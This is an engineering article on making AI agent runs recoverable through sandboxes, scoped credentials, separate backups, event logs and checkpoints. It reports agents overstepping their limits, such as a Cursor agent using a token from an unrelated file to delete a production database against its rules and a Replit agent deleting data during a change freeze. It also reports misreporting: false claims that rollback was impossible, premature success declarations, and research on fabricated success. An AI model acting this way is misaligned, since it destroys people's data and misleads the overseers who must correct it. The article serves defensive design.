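# Infrastructure for recovering from AI agent failures: isolation, saved state, checkpoints, logs, verification and retry limits

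## What can go wrong in an agent run and what recovery requires

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, until the task is complete or something ends the run. Companies use agents to change software, move data between systems and deal with customers. Because nobody approves every step, an agent's mistakes affect real files and accounts, and a crash can leave a job half done. Recovery means reaching a state from which the work can safely continue. It depends mostly on ordinary engineering around the model.

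For example, a company that sells software subscriptions might have an agent upgrade its billing service in about 40 steps. The agent reads the code and plans in steps 1 to 10, then edits files and runs tests in steps 11 to 24. In steps 25 to 28, it migrates the staging database, a test copy of the live one, to a new layout. At step 30, it renews one customer's subscription through an outside payment service to test the new code on a real payment. At step 34, it emails customers about their new invoices. It finishes with final tests and a report.

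### The loop and the places where state lives

Each of those steps goes through the same loop. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, assembles the context, which consists of the instructions, earlier messages and results that the model receives at that step. The model outputs a tool call, which requests one action such as running a shell command or contacting the payment service. The harness performs the action in the surrounding environment (the disk, the network, other companies' services), adds the result to the context and starts the next round. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a paper from IBM's research laboratory, Steinder and Franke (2026) point out that nobody can know the loop's length, cost or path in advance, because they depend on what the model produces at each turn. The same job can take different routes when started twice from the same point, so rerunning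 a failed job is an unreliable way to reproduce the failure or to get back to where the job stood.

The model stores nothing between calls. The state that builds up during a run is in five other places, and a crash affects each one differently.

| Where state lives | In the billing job | After the harness crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions, the plan, test output, replies from the payment service | Gone, unless the harness wrote it to lasting storage |
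| Harness | Step number, count of retries, a call still awaiting its reply | Gone, on the same condition |
| Workspace (the files the agent is working on) | Edited code, the migration script | Survives if the disk outlives the machine or container |
| Running processes | A test server, an open database session | May die with the machine, or run on with nothing controlling them |
| Outside services | The staging database, the customer's charge, the emails | Unchanged |

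After a crash at step 31, the workspace contains the new code and the payment service has recorded a charge, but a fresh context has no record of either. Saving everything does not by itself remove the mismatch. MongoDB's guide *State & Persistence* (2026) describes the common production setup, which writes business data, conversation and saved progress to storage at different times and by different paths. A crash between any two of those writes can leave the stores inconsistent.

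### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an interruption. The machine runs out of memory, an operator deploys a new version of the harness, or a network link drops, and the process ends between two steps or in the middle of one. The work itself was sound, but the run loses any progress the harness had not saved. MongoDB cites the software engineer Addy Osmani's example of an agent that worked through 200 documents in four hours, failed on the next one and started over.

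Tools and services can also fail while the run carries on. The payment service may reject a request because it has received too many, or the agent may pick the wrong interface or get a parameter wrong. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents working in production, lists such causes under "action anomalies". The caller at least receives an error, which often means that nothing has changed, so the harness or the model can correct the request and send it again.

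When a call's outcome is unknown, the harness can't tell whether it is safe to retry. If the connection drops after the harness asks the payment service to renew the subscription at step 30, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the customer and only the reply was lost. Sending the request again risks a second charge, while moving on risks leaving the renewal unpaid. A restored run can also repeat a call that succeeded. In a scenario from Zheng and colleagues that MongoDB describes, an agent resumes from a saved copy that predates a $500 transfer and sends the transfer again under a new identifier, so the bank doesn't recognize the duplicate and charges the customer twice.

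An agent can get the work wrong even when every call succeeds. Suppose that at step 12 the agent mistakes the column of sign-up dates for the column of renewal dates. The code runs, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them on the same assumption. The migration copies the wrong dates, and the first symptom is a charge at step 30 to a customer whose renewal is months away. Steinder and Franke call this delay "temporal displacement"; their example is an outdated memory record at step 3 that surfaces as a failure at step 18. They argue that monitoring designed for web services tends to miss such errors because it counts a service as healthy when the service returns the standard success code, whatever the reply contains.

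The remaining kind of failure is damage, where the agent destroys or exposes something of value, or sends it to the wrong place. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. An agent can do this kind of harm using permissions it legitimately holds. Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that turns an instruction to "clean up old records" into a bulk deletion. Attackers can also cause such harm by planting instructions in text that the agent will read, as Wang and colleagues note.

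One incident can involve several of these kinds of failure, as a second case in Vanlightly's essay did. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files in a directory into a new subdirectory. The command to create the subdirectory failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked and moved each file to the missing directory. Such a move typically just renames the file, so each move overwrote the file before it. The agent then listed the old directory, found it empty and declared that stage of the work complete, although the directory would have been empty whether the files had been moved successfully or destroyed. Listing the new directory after the first command would have revealed the error before any file moved. When the user asked for everything back, the agent's context still described files in a folder that had never existed, and the agent had no files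 left to restore.

### Why length makes recovery necessary

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and none are repaired. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the 40-step billing job succeeds 67% of the time and a 200-step job 13% of the time. Raising the 200-step job to 90% solely by making each step more reliable would require about 99.95% per step, or one error in about 1,900 steps.

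Repair can raise the success rate even if the agent still makes errors on 1% of steps. If checks catch 90% of errors and the agent fixes those, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the two jobs succeed 96% and 82% of the time. Saved progress reduces the work repeated after an error. If a check catches every error immediately but the run must restart from step 1, the expected number of steps needed for *n* successes in a row is (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a step succeeds. That is about 646 steps for the 200-step job, compared with about 202 if the run can repeat only the failed step.

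Neither assumption holds in real runs. Coding agents constantly repair their own errors by reading a failed test and editing again, so 13% is too low for work that comes with good tests. Errors are also not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a Berkeley group that evaluates AI models, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors would have spread the failures far more evenly across tasks. For a large share of tasks, then, running the same agent again from the start doesn't help, and something about the attempt has to change.

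The same page defines the best-known measure of how much an agent can take on, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to bound the estimate from above. Since May, METR has warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The usable estimate is therefore that leading agents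 have even odds of completing software tasks of at least 12 to 16 hours, with no firm upper limit for the newest models.

METR says that number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on its own, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its tasks are also self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about work inside the two companies. METR's horizon at 80% reliability had reached four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On the companies' own tasks, the 80% horizon was only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The size of the gap is open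 to dispute because internal research at an AI company is only one kind of work and the two scales measure human time differently. Still, anyone who gives an agent an hour of messy work should expect more than one run in five to go wrong.

Longer runs are also more likely to be interrupted. MongoDB says the chance of an interruption "approaches one" in runs of several hours, but gives no rate. If interruptions happen once a day on average, about 15% of four-hour runs and 63% of 24-hour runs would have at least one. METR's experience suggests that interruptions are fairly common. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure or the tasks break.

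### What an action leaves behind

How much a recovery can fix depends on what the agent has already done. The edit to the billing code is reversible, because restoring the earlier copy of the file undoes it exactly. The renewal at step 30 is compensatable, meaning that the charge cannot be undone but a refund can offset it. The idea of compensation goes back to database research on long transactions. The email at step 34 is irreversible, since it can be neither undone nor offset. Vanlightly points out that a recipient cannot unread the first message, even if a correction follows.

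Preparation can change whether an action is reversible. The staging migration is reversible if someone took a snapshot of the database before step 25. Without one, the old layout and any data that the migration dropped may be gone. Vanlightly makes the same point about a file with no backup and a cloud server with no snapshot. The harness therefore has to classify each action before making the call, while it can still take a copy or ask a person. Steinder and Franke want the platform to classify every tool call this way and to block irreversible ones that lack special authorisation, but they note that tools do not declare their side effects. The classification also depends on the call's arguments, because the same deletion command can remove one test record or every customer.

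### The recovery sequence

Wang and colleagues divide the operation of agents into monitoring, anomaly detection, finding the root cause, and resolution. For a single run, it helps to describe resolution in more detail, so that the full sequence is noticing the failure, stopping the run, finding the cause, restoring a good state, and then resuming or handing over to a person.

Noticing a failure requires observability and verification. Observability means keeping a record of each step that the agent cannot alter, and verification means comparing the actual state of files and services with what should be true after a step. The agent's own account is not enough because, according to research that Steinder and Franke cite, agents under pressure can fabricate success or delete the evidence of failure.

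Recovery starts with stopping the agent, before diagnosing the failure, because the agent keeps acting while it runs. Isolation limits how much it can reach before anyone notices. Retry limits end runs that are making no progress. MongoDB's collection of anecdotes includes one such run, a re-planning loop that lasted 63 hours and cost $4,200.

The cause of a failure has to be known before state is restored, because the restore point may otherwise come after the original error. If an agent misreads a column at step 12 and makes a wrong charge at step 30 as a result, restoring a copy from step 24 also restores the mistake. A frequent series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of chosen state, is therefore more useful than a single recent one. Restoring the code and the database doesn't reverse the charge, so it has to be refunded separately. State that the harness keeps outside its own process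 shows which steps had finished and which calls were still waiting for a reply. Without it, there is no reliable way to tell where the run should resume.

Whether an agent should carry out its own recovery is disputed. Vanlightly doubts it, because the faults behind a failure also undermine the attempt to fix it. Steinder and Franke go further, writing that models cannot detect their own errors or correct themselves without external feedback. Agents that debug code don't necessarily contradict this, because a failing test is external feedback, and somebody had to build the system that runs the test and passes on the result. In the Replit case, the agent's diagnosis was wrong, but the data was still recovered because a rollback existed that did not depend on the agent, and Lemkin tried it.

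## Confining the run: sandboxes, credentials and separate backups

Confining a run means limiting, before it starts, which files, services and accounts the agent can change, and keeping everything needed for recovery where the agent can't access it. The usual starting point is a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can use. Many people run coding agents without one. Of the 68 coding-agent users surveyed in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal.

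### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's commands on the host's own kernel and restrict them with rules. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool of the same name that gives the kernel a list of folders a command may read or write, a list of network ports it may use, and a filter that refuses certain system calls. The rules also apply to any program the command starts. Nothing gets copied, so the command works on the host's real files, except those the rules block.

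A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own filesystem and its own view of running processes and the network. If an agent deletes everything it can find in a container, it destroys the container's files and any host folder the operator connected, or mounted, with write access. The container shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to break the separation, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared clusters of machines.

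gVisor, a system from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself, which leaves much less of the host's kernel exposed. Programs that make many system calls, such as software builds, run more slowly, and some depend on details that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. It shares with the host only the hardware, the program that manages virtual machines, and any folders and connections the operator passes through. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use Firecracker.

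The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, and the ratings of strength and running overhead come from Anthropic's current documentation for developers who deploy agents.

| Sandbox | Shares with the host | Start-up | Strength | Running overhead | Enough when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, installed programs, real files | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Good | Very low | An operator is guarding a machine against an agent's mistakes |
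| Container (Docker) | Kernel | 300 ms | Depends on setup | Low | The job needs its own installed software and the code is not hostile |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel | 200 ms | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Nobody has reviewed the code, and it makes few system calls |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and the virtual machine manager | 100 ms | Excellent if set up correctly | High | The code may be hostile, or several customers share a machine |

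Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, describe a start-up test only for Sandlock and Docker, on one six-core workstation, so the other times are rough guides. The differences matter when every command gets a fresh sandbox. For two hundred commands, starting containers would take about a minute in total, and starting Sandlock would take just over a second. If one sandbox serves the whole session, the delay is trivial next to the model calls, each of which can take seconds.

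Operators can also hide the delay of starting a sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, so that nothing carries over between users, and points to a project that keeps a pool of them already running in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. Anthropic changed its hosted agent service to create a container only when the agent needs one. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%. Rental companies charge for sandboxes by the second, by the request or by the hour, and Anthropic suggests per-second billing for short bursts of work and hourly billing for long sessions.

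For accidental damage, the limits below matter more than the type of sandbox. Much of the comparison between sandboxes is about hostile code, which may attack the kernel. An agent that makes a mistake usually misuses a folder, address or password that someone left within reach. For example, a developer's home directory is safer from an agent in a plain container that doesn't mount it than from one in a microVM that mounts it as writable.

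### Files and network addresses

In the billing job, the agent needs write access to one copy of the billing code and a folder for temporary files, and read access to the libraries the code uses. It doesn't need access to the developer's home directory, the company's other projects or the files where command-line tools keep their passwords.

Default settings rarely match such a list. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox for shell commands is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can then write to the working directory and a temporary directory. Reading is much less restricted. An earlier version of the documentation says that, by default, commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission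 rules, or any local tool servers, which run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen a setting that makes it exit instead. To put one boundary around everything, an operator has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

Giving an agent a separate folder doesn't confine it either. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's since-deleted Reddit post about an AI agent that was told to test repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. One copy contained 614 Windows junctions, folder-like links that pointed back to the live files. When the agent cleaned out the copy, it deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the Git version history that should have been used to restore them, because the repository was on the same machine. If the operating system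 had blocked writes outside the test folder, the live files would have survived despite the junctions. Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so that protection would have had to come from a Linux layer or a virtual machine.

Network access needs its own list of allowed addresses, which starts empty. The billing job needs the package registry, the staging database and the payment service. Claude Code sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each address against the list. Sandlock can also check the type of request and the path within a site, so that an agent could read records from a service but not send it a deletion request. For encrypted traffic, this requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate that lets the proxy read the request. Sandlock can also cut network access partway through a run, for example when the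 test program starts, because installing packages requires the network but the tests that follow usually don't.

### Credentials and delayed deletion

Most damage outside the sandbox requires a credential, such as a token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. A token can be limited to one environment, such as staging but not production, and separately to certain operations, such as reading but not deleting. Abdelwahab, an employee of the application and database host Railway, describes the company's four levels of access in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An account token reaches everything the customer has, a workspace token reaches one team's projects, and a project token reaches one project and can be limited to one environment. The fourth level, for outside applications, carries specific permissions that the user grants. The first three limit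 where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of them as limiting which operations it allows.

An agent can still do harm with a narrow token, within the token's limits. Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox because limiting a token relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with it, and models keep improving. For Git, the setup process uses the repository's token before the agent starts, so the agent can fetch and publish code without handling the token. Other credentials sit in a vault. When the agent calls an outside tool, a proxy, often called a broker, fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the call.

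A broker that only attaches the right password would still carry out a mistaken deletion, so it has to check the request as well. For example, the research system in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) allows an operation only if the agent holds permission for that particular resource, the operation falls within any limits set for the task, the budget covers it, and policy or a person approves it. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. Zhang's scripted tests recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they don't show that operators write good rules.

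The service can add its own protections. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives example rules under which a Kubernetes cluster rejects an agent's request to delete a running application and directs the agent to submit the change for review. The service can also delay deletion by hiding the data at once but erasing it only after a waiting period, so a mistake that nobody caught beforehand can still be reversed during that period. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and the company's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay in April 2026.

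Resource caps stop an agent from accidentally starting too many processes or filling the memory. Sandlock refuses new processes above a limit and ends a program that requests too much memory. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code, and recommend the kernel's own resource limits for hostile code. A sandbox can't track the cost of model calls, because the harness makes them from outside it, so the spending cap belongs in the harness. A $500 cap would have ended MongoDB's 63-hour, $4,200 loop after about seven and a half hours, if the spending was even.

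### What has to stay outside the sandbox

The first version of Anthropic's hosted service kept the event log, the harness and the agent's working environment in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a network fault or a dead container, and they could investigate only by opening a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data. Anthropic then separated the three components. If the working environment's container dies, the harness now receives a tool call error, and if the harness fails, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event.

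The same separation protects the records from the agent. A safe layout has three zones. The first is a sandbox that holds the workspace and runs the agent's commands. The second is a control zone that the agent can send requests to but cannot write in. The third is a backup account whose credentials are in neither of the other zones. In the billing job, the model requests a subscription renewal, and the harness writes the request to the event log and passes it to the broker. The broker checks the request, adds the credential and calls the payment service. The reply returns by the same route, and the harness logs it before passing it to the model. The sandbox has no direct connection to the payment service, the log or the backups.

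| Component | Zone | If the agent could write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Control | A cleanup could erase the evidence of what went wrong |
| Checkpoint store | Control | The agent could delete the copies along with the files, as happened to the Git history |
| Retry counters and spending caps | Control | A rollback of the workspace would reset the count, and a failing run could repeat forever |
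| Verifier (the program that checks results) | Control | The agent could change the check until its work passed |
| Permissions and credentials | Control, in the broker | A mistaken action could use any password the agent found |
| Backups | Backup account | One deletion could remove the data and its copy |

Restoring a checkpoint that includes an agent's saved permissions could return access that an operator has since withdrawn. Agent libOS compares the saved permissions with the current ones, and withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn. Records in the control zone aren't tamper-proof, though. Zhang notes that an administrator with direct access to the database can still alter the evidence, and a faulty harness can write a false entry.

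### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane, the company's founder, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a disk that Railway provided. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which Railway's API accepted without requiring confirmation.

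The volume held the production database. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Accounts of how much data was recovered conflict because many rely on Crane's Saturday post, which came before the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's later post that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also confirmed the recovery to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane and Railway therefore agree that the data came back, but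 the word "all" is Railway's. The restore took 30 minutes once Crane and Cooper were in contact, about two days after the deletion. Railway keeps disaster copies at another site, but neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab states whether the restored data came from those or from PocketOS's own backups.

Several limits could have changed the outcome, and they differ in how much they would have helped.

Changing the type of sandbox alone would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent sent a valid request with a valid token, which it could also have done from inside a microVM. A cap on processor use or spending would not have helped either, because the deletion took nine seconds.

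Restricting which files the agent could read might have kept it from getting the token. Crane doesn't say where the file containing the token was. Mounting only the project folder would have been enough if the file was outside it, but if the file was inside, the operator would have needed a rule blocking that file.

A list of allowed addresses would have stopped the request only if it left out Railway's address, which an agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway might well need. Checking the type and path of the request would not have separated safe requests from dangerous ones, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which every request goes to the same path and the body names the operation. Only a broker that read the body could have refused the deletion and let other requests through.

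A narrower token would have been more reliable. Limiting the token to domain changes would have prevented the loss whichever environment it covered. A token limited to staging should not have worked on a production volume either, but Crane needed the token to manage domains, probably in production, and a project token for production might still have permitted the deletion. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all, while Abdelwahab says the right scope existed but Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious.

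Delayed deletion would have turned the incident into a brief outage. Crane contacted Railway publicly within 10 minutes, well within the 48-hour delay that applied to deletions made through the dashboard. Deletions made through the API had no such delay. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the delay to every deletion and to the backups.

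The delay applies to deleting volumes, not to deleting data inside them. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad had deleted a database's contents but left its volume in place. A reply said Railway could do nothing unless the user had made or enabled backups.

Recovering from that kind of loss requires a separate backup. A daily copy in an account that the token couldn't reach would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day of bookings, and Crane could have restored it without waiting for Railway. The disaster copies were separate, but Crane didn't know about them and had no way to restore them. Railway now also offers continuous archiving of database changes to storage separate from the volume, so customers can restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

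Written instructions were PocketOS's only limit on the agent. Its project rules and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands without being asked. When Crane questioned it, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it after the deletion, but the deletion shows that an instruction in the context doesn't enforce anything.

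### The television edit

Without a working separate copy, a deletion can mean months of repeated work. In a case reported in October 2026, the finished edit of a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge* disappeared from the server of its production company, Mastiff, weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Neither account has been settled publicly, but the backup system failed in both. The raw footage survived, so editors have to repeat months of work to cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, as Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season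 was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports. PocketOS was running on its full data again after about two days because it had a usable copy.

### What isolation cannot undo

Isolation doesn't reverse an effect that the operator allowed. In the billing job, the agent may renew subscriptions and email customers. If it charges the wrong customer at step 30, the charge passes every check on files, addresses and credentials, because charging customers is part of the task. Similarly, a token limited to the staging database protects production, but the agent can still ruin the staging data, which the operator then has to restore from a snapshot.

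Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to files, show them to the operator, and then apply or discard them. Wang and Zheng note that it can't do this for network requests, which take effect elsewhere as soon as they are sent. They propose that the proxy hold outgoing requests until the operator accepts the step, but have not built this. Holding requests would work for the email at step 34, which can wait. The renewal at step 30 is harder, because the agent needs the payment service's reply to know whether its new code works.

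## Keeping the run's state outside the agent process

Confinement limits what a run can damage, but the run can still stop at any moment. Suppose the machine hosting the harness restarts during step 27 of the billing job, while a command is migrating the staging database. The edited code and the half-finished migration survive, but the new harness process starts with an empty memory. How much of the first 26 steps it must repeat depends on what the old process saved to storage that survived the restart.

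### What the new process needs

| What must survive | Where it usually sits | If the crash destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages: instructions, model replies, tool results | Context, held in the harness's memory | The agent reads the code and plans again, perhaps differently |
| Plan and progress | Context, sometimes also a notes file | The new process can't tell that steps 25 and 26 already changed the database |
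| Pending calls | Harness memory | Nothing shows that step 27 sent a command and got no reply |
| Approvals | Context or harness memory | The harness has to ask the operator again |
| Budgets spent | Harness memory | The counters restart at zero, so a job that keeps crashing can pass its cap |
| Identifiers of external effects | Tool results in the context | Nobody knows which database snapshot predates step 25 or, later, which charge to refund |

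A crash destroys all six if they exist only in the model's context or the process's memory. MongoDB recommends keeping this state separate from the agent's long-term memory, such as user preferences, because the two need different expiry dates and access rules.

### The event log

An event log, an append-only record kept outside the agent's process, can hold the run's state. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness whose log contains messages, tool calls, results, permission grants and budget changes. The harness uses only the log to compute whether to send the model a notice, call the model or end the turn, so a new process that reads the same log computes the same next action.

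For each step of the billing job, the harness would work in this order:

1. It sends the context to the model and logs the reply, including the tool call and its arguments.
2. It checks whether the agent may make the call and logs the decision.
3. It logs that the call is about to start, with an identifier.
4. It performs the call.
5. It logs the result, then passes it on.

*Agentao* (2026) similarly requires a permission decision for every attempted call, and a start and an end for every call that runs. The order matters most around step 4. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design rules drawn from building one harness and testing ten others, requires the harness to log a call with side effects before the tool starts and to log the result before showing it to anyone.

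After the crash, the new process reads the log from the top, reusing each recorded model reply and tool result instead of calling the model or running the tool again. It gets through 26 steps this way. At step 27 it finds a recorded start with no result. The migration command may have finished, stopped halfway or never begun, and the log can't show which, because running the command and recording its result are separate operations. Joshi gives two acceptable responses. The harness can tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call, or it can refuse to continue until a person resolves the uncertainty.

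The log also has to survive the crash. Joshi's harness passes each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if the process dies. Surviving a power cut requires forcing each entry onto the storage device, which is slower. A crash can leave a half-written last line, which the new process must skip. Two processes must never append to the same log at the same time, so the harness takes a lock or a lease (a claim on the log that expires unless its holder renews it).

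### Why the model's replies must be in the log

Durable execution recovers a failed program by running it again and substituting recorded results. It works only if the program makes the same decisions the second time. Vanlightly (2025) gives the example of a shop's program that charges a customer's loyalty points if there are enough and the customer's card if not. It takes the points, then fails while sending the receipt. On the second run it looks up the customer again, finds too few points and charges the card as well. Recording the result of the first lookup and reusing it makes the program take the same branch.

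The log needs to record the model's decisions as well as tool results, because the model makes most of an agent's decisions and can answer differently when asked again. Temporal (2025), a company that makes a workflow engine, describes a travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. Restarted without a record of its decisions, it books flights to Japan. In the billing job, the model might have renamed a database column at step 25 but choose to add a new one on a second attempt. The recorded results of steps 25 and 26 would then not match the agent's new plan.

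The harness also needs a way to match each request to its recorded answer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model reply under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. In strict mode, the system compares the new run with the recorded one event by event and stops at the first difference. If someone edited the agent's instructions between the crash and the restart, the replay would fail visibly.

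*LogAct* (2026) objects to using durable workflow engines for agents. These engines assume that a developer has planned the control flow in advance and written an action to offset each step, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes and has no predefined way to undo them. Temporal's reply is that only the loop has to be predictable, and the program that asks the model, runs the tool it chose and adds the result is the same whatever the model chooses. This answers the objection about control flow, because recorded replies fix the path up to the crash and the agent can choose freely after it. The objection about undoing steps still holds, because replay doesn't reverse completed actions and would leave a half-finished migration in place.

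### What four systems save

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of nodes, each of which might call the model or run a tool. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, it saves the graph's state after every super-step, a round that runs all the scheduled nodes. The saved state includes the messages, intermediate results and which nodes come next. The developer chooses when LangGraph writes this state. In "exit" mode it writes only when the run ends, so a crash loses everything. In "async" mode it writes while the next step runs, so a crash may lose the latest save. In "sync" mode it writes before the next step starts, which suits the billing job because each step already waits seconds for a model.

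CrewAI, a framework for dividing tasks among several agents, saves a run's state when chosen events occur, by default when a task finishes. It can also save after every model call, but this creates many more files. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and continues the run, so an operator may learn only after a crash that the last save is old. A restore omits guardrails (checks on a task's output) that are written as functions, so a resumed run can continue without a check that the original run had.

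Both frameworks leave the agent's files and running programs as they are (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Safe to Resume?*). Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves more: the agent's own state, chosen folders in the sandbox, and the run's stored data and event history (UK AISI, *Agent Checkpointing*). By default, it saves each time the run has used another 500,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. It waits for the current turn to finish, so a ten-minute command can delay the save by up to ten minutes. Inspect also restores the main totals of tokens, cost, turns and time, so a crash doesn't reset the budget, but running programs are lost. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, the guide to its own evaluation platform, checkpointing is off by default and most current agents don't support it yet.

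Temporal keeps the event log on a separate server. In Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, the worker process running the program dies partway through. After a time limit expires, 10 seconds by default, the server schedules the work again. A worker then reruns the program from its original input, taking the results of completed calls from the server's log.

The table compares these designs for the crash at step 27, assuming that each step uses 30,000 tokens and that the job's first three tasks end at steps 10, 24 and 28.

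| What the system saves | Last save before the crash | Completed steps repeated | Tokens spent again on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 26 | 780,000 |
| Inspect, every 500,000 tokens | After step 17 | 9 | 270,000 |
| CrewAI, after each task | After step 24 | 2 | 60,000 |
| LangGraph, "sync" mode, with model and tool calls in separate nodes | After the model's choice in step 27 | 0 | 0 |
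| Temporal, a log entry for each call | After the model's choice in step 27 | 0 | 0 |

The counts don't measure the full problem, because a repeated step starts from a different state than the first attempt did. With no saved state, the agent plans again from code it has already edited. With a save per task, it repeats steps 25 and 26 on a database those steps have already changed. If step 25 renamed a column, the second attempt fails, and if step 26 copied rows, the second attempt may duplicate them. Inspect would return the files to step 17 but leave the database at step 27, so the code and the database would not match.

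Nothing in the five rows is enough on its own to recover step 27 safely. LangGraph and Temporal would normally run its command a second time because neither has a stored result for it. The command has to be safe to repeat, or the harness has to check the database before rerunning it.

### Framework checkpoints or a workflow engine

The strongest criticism of framework checkpoints comes from Restate, which makes a competing workflow engine. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026), a post on Restate's blog, argues that saving an agent's state solves only a small part of the problem. Some of the post's criticisms are more consistent with LangGraph's documentation than others.

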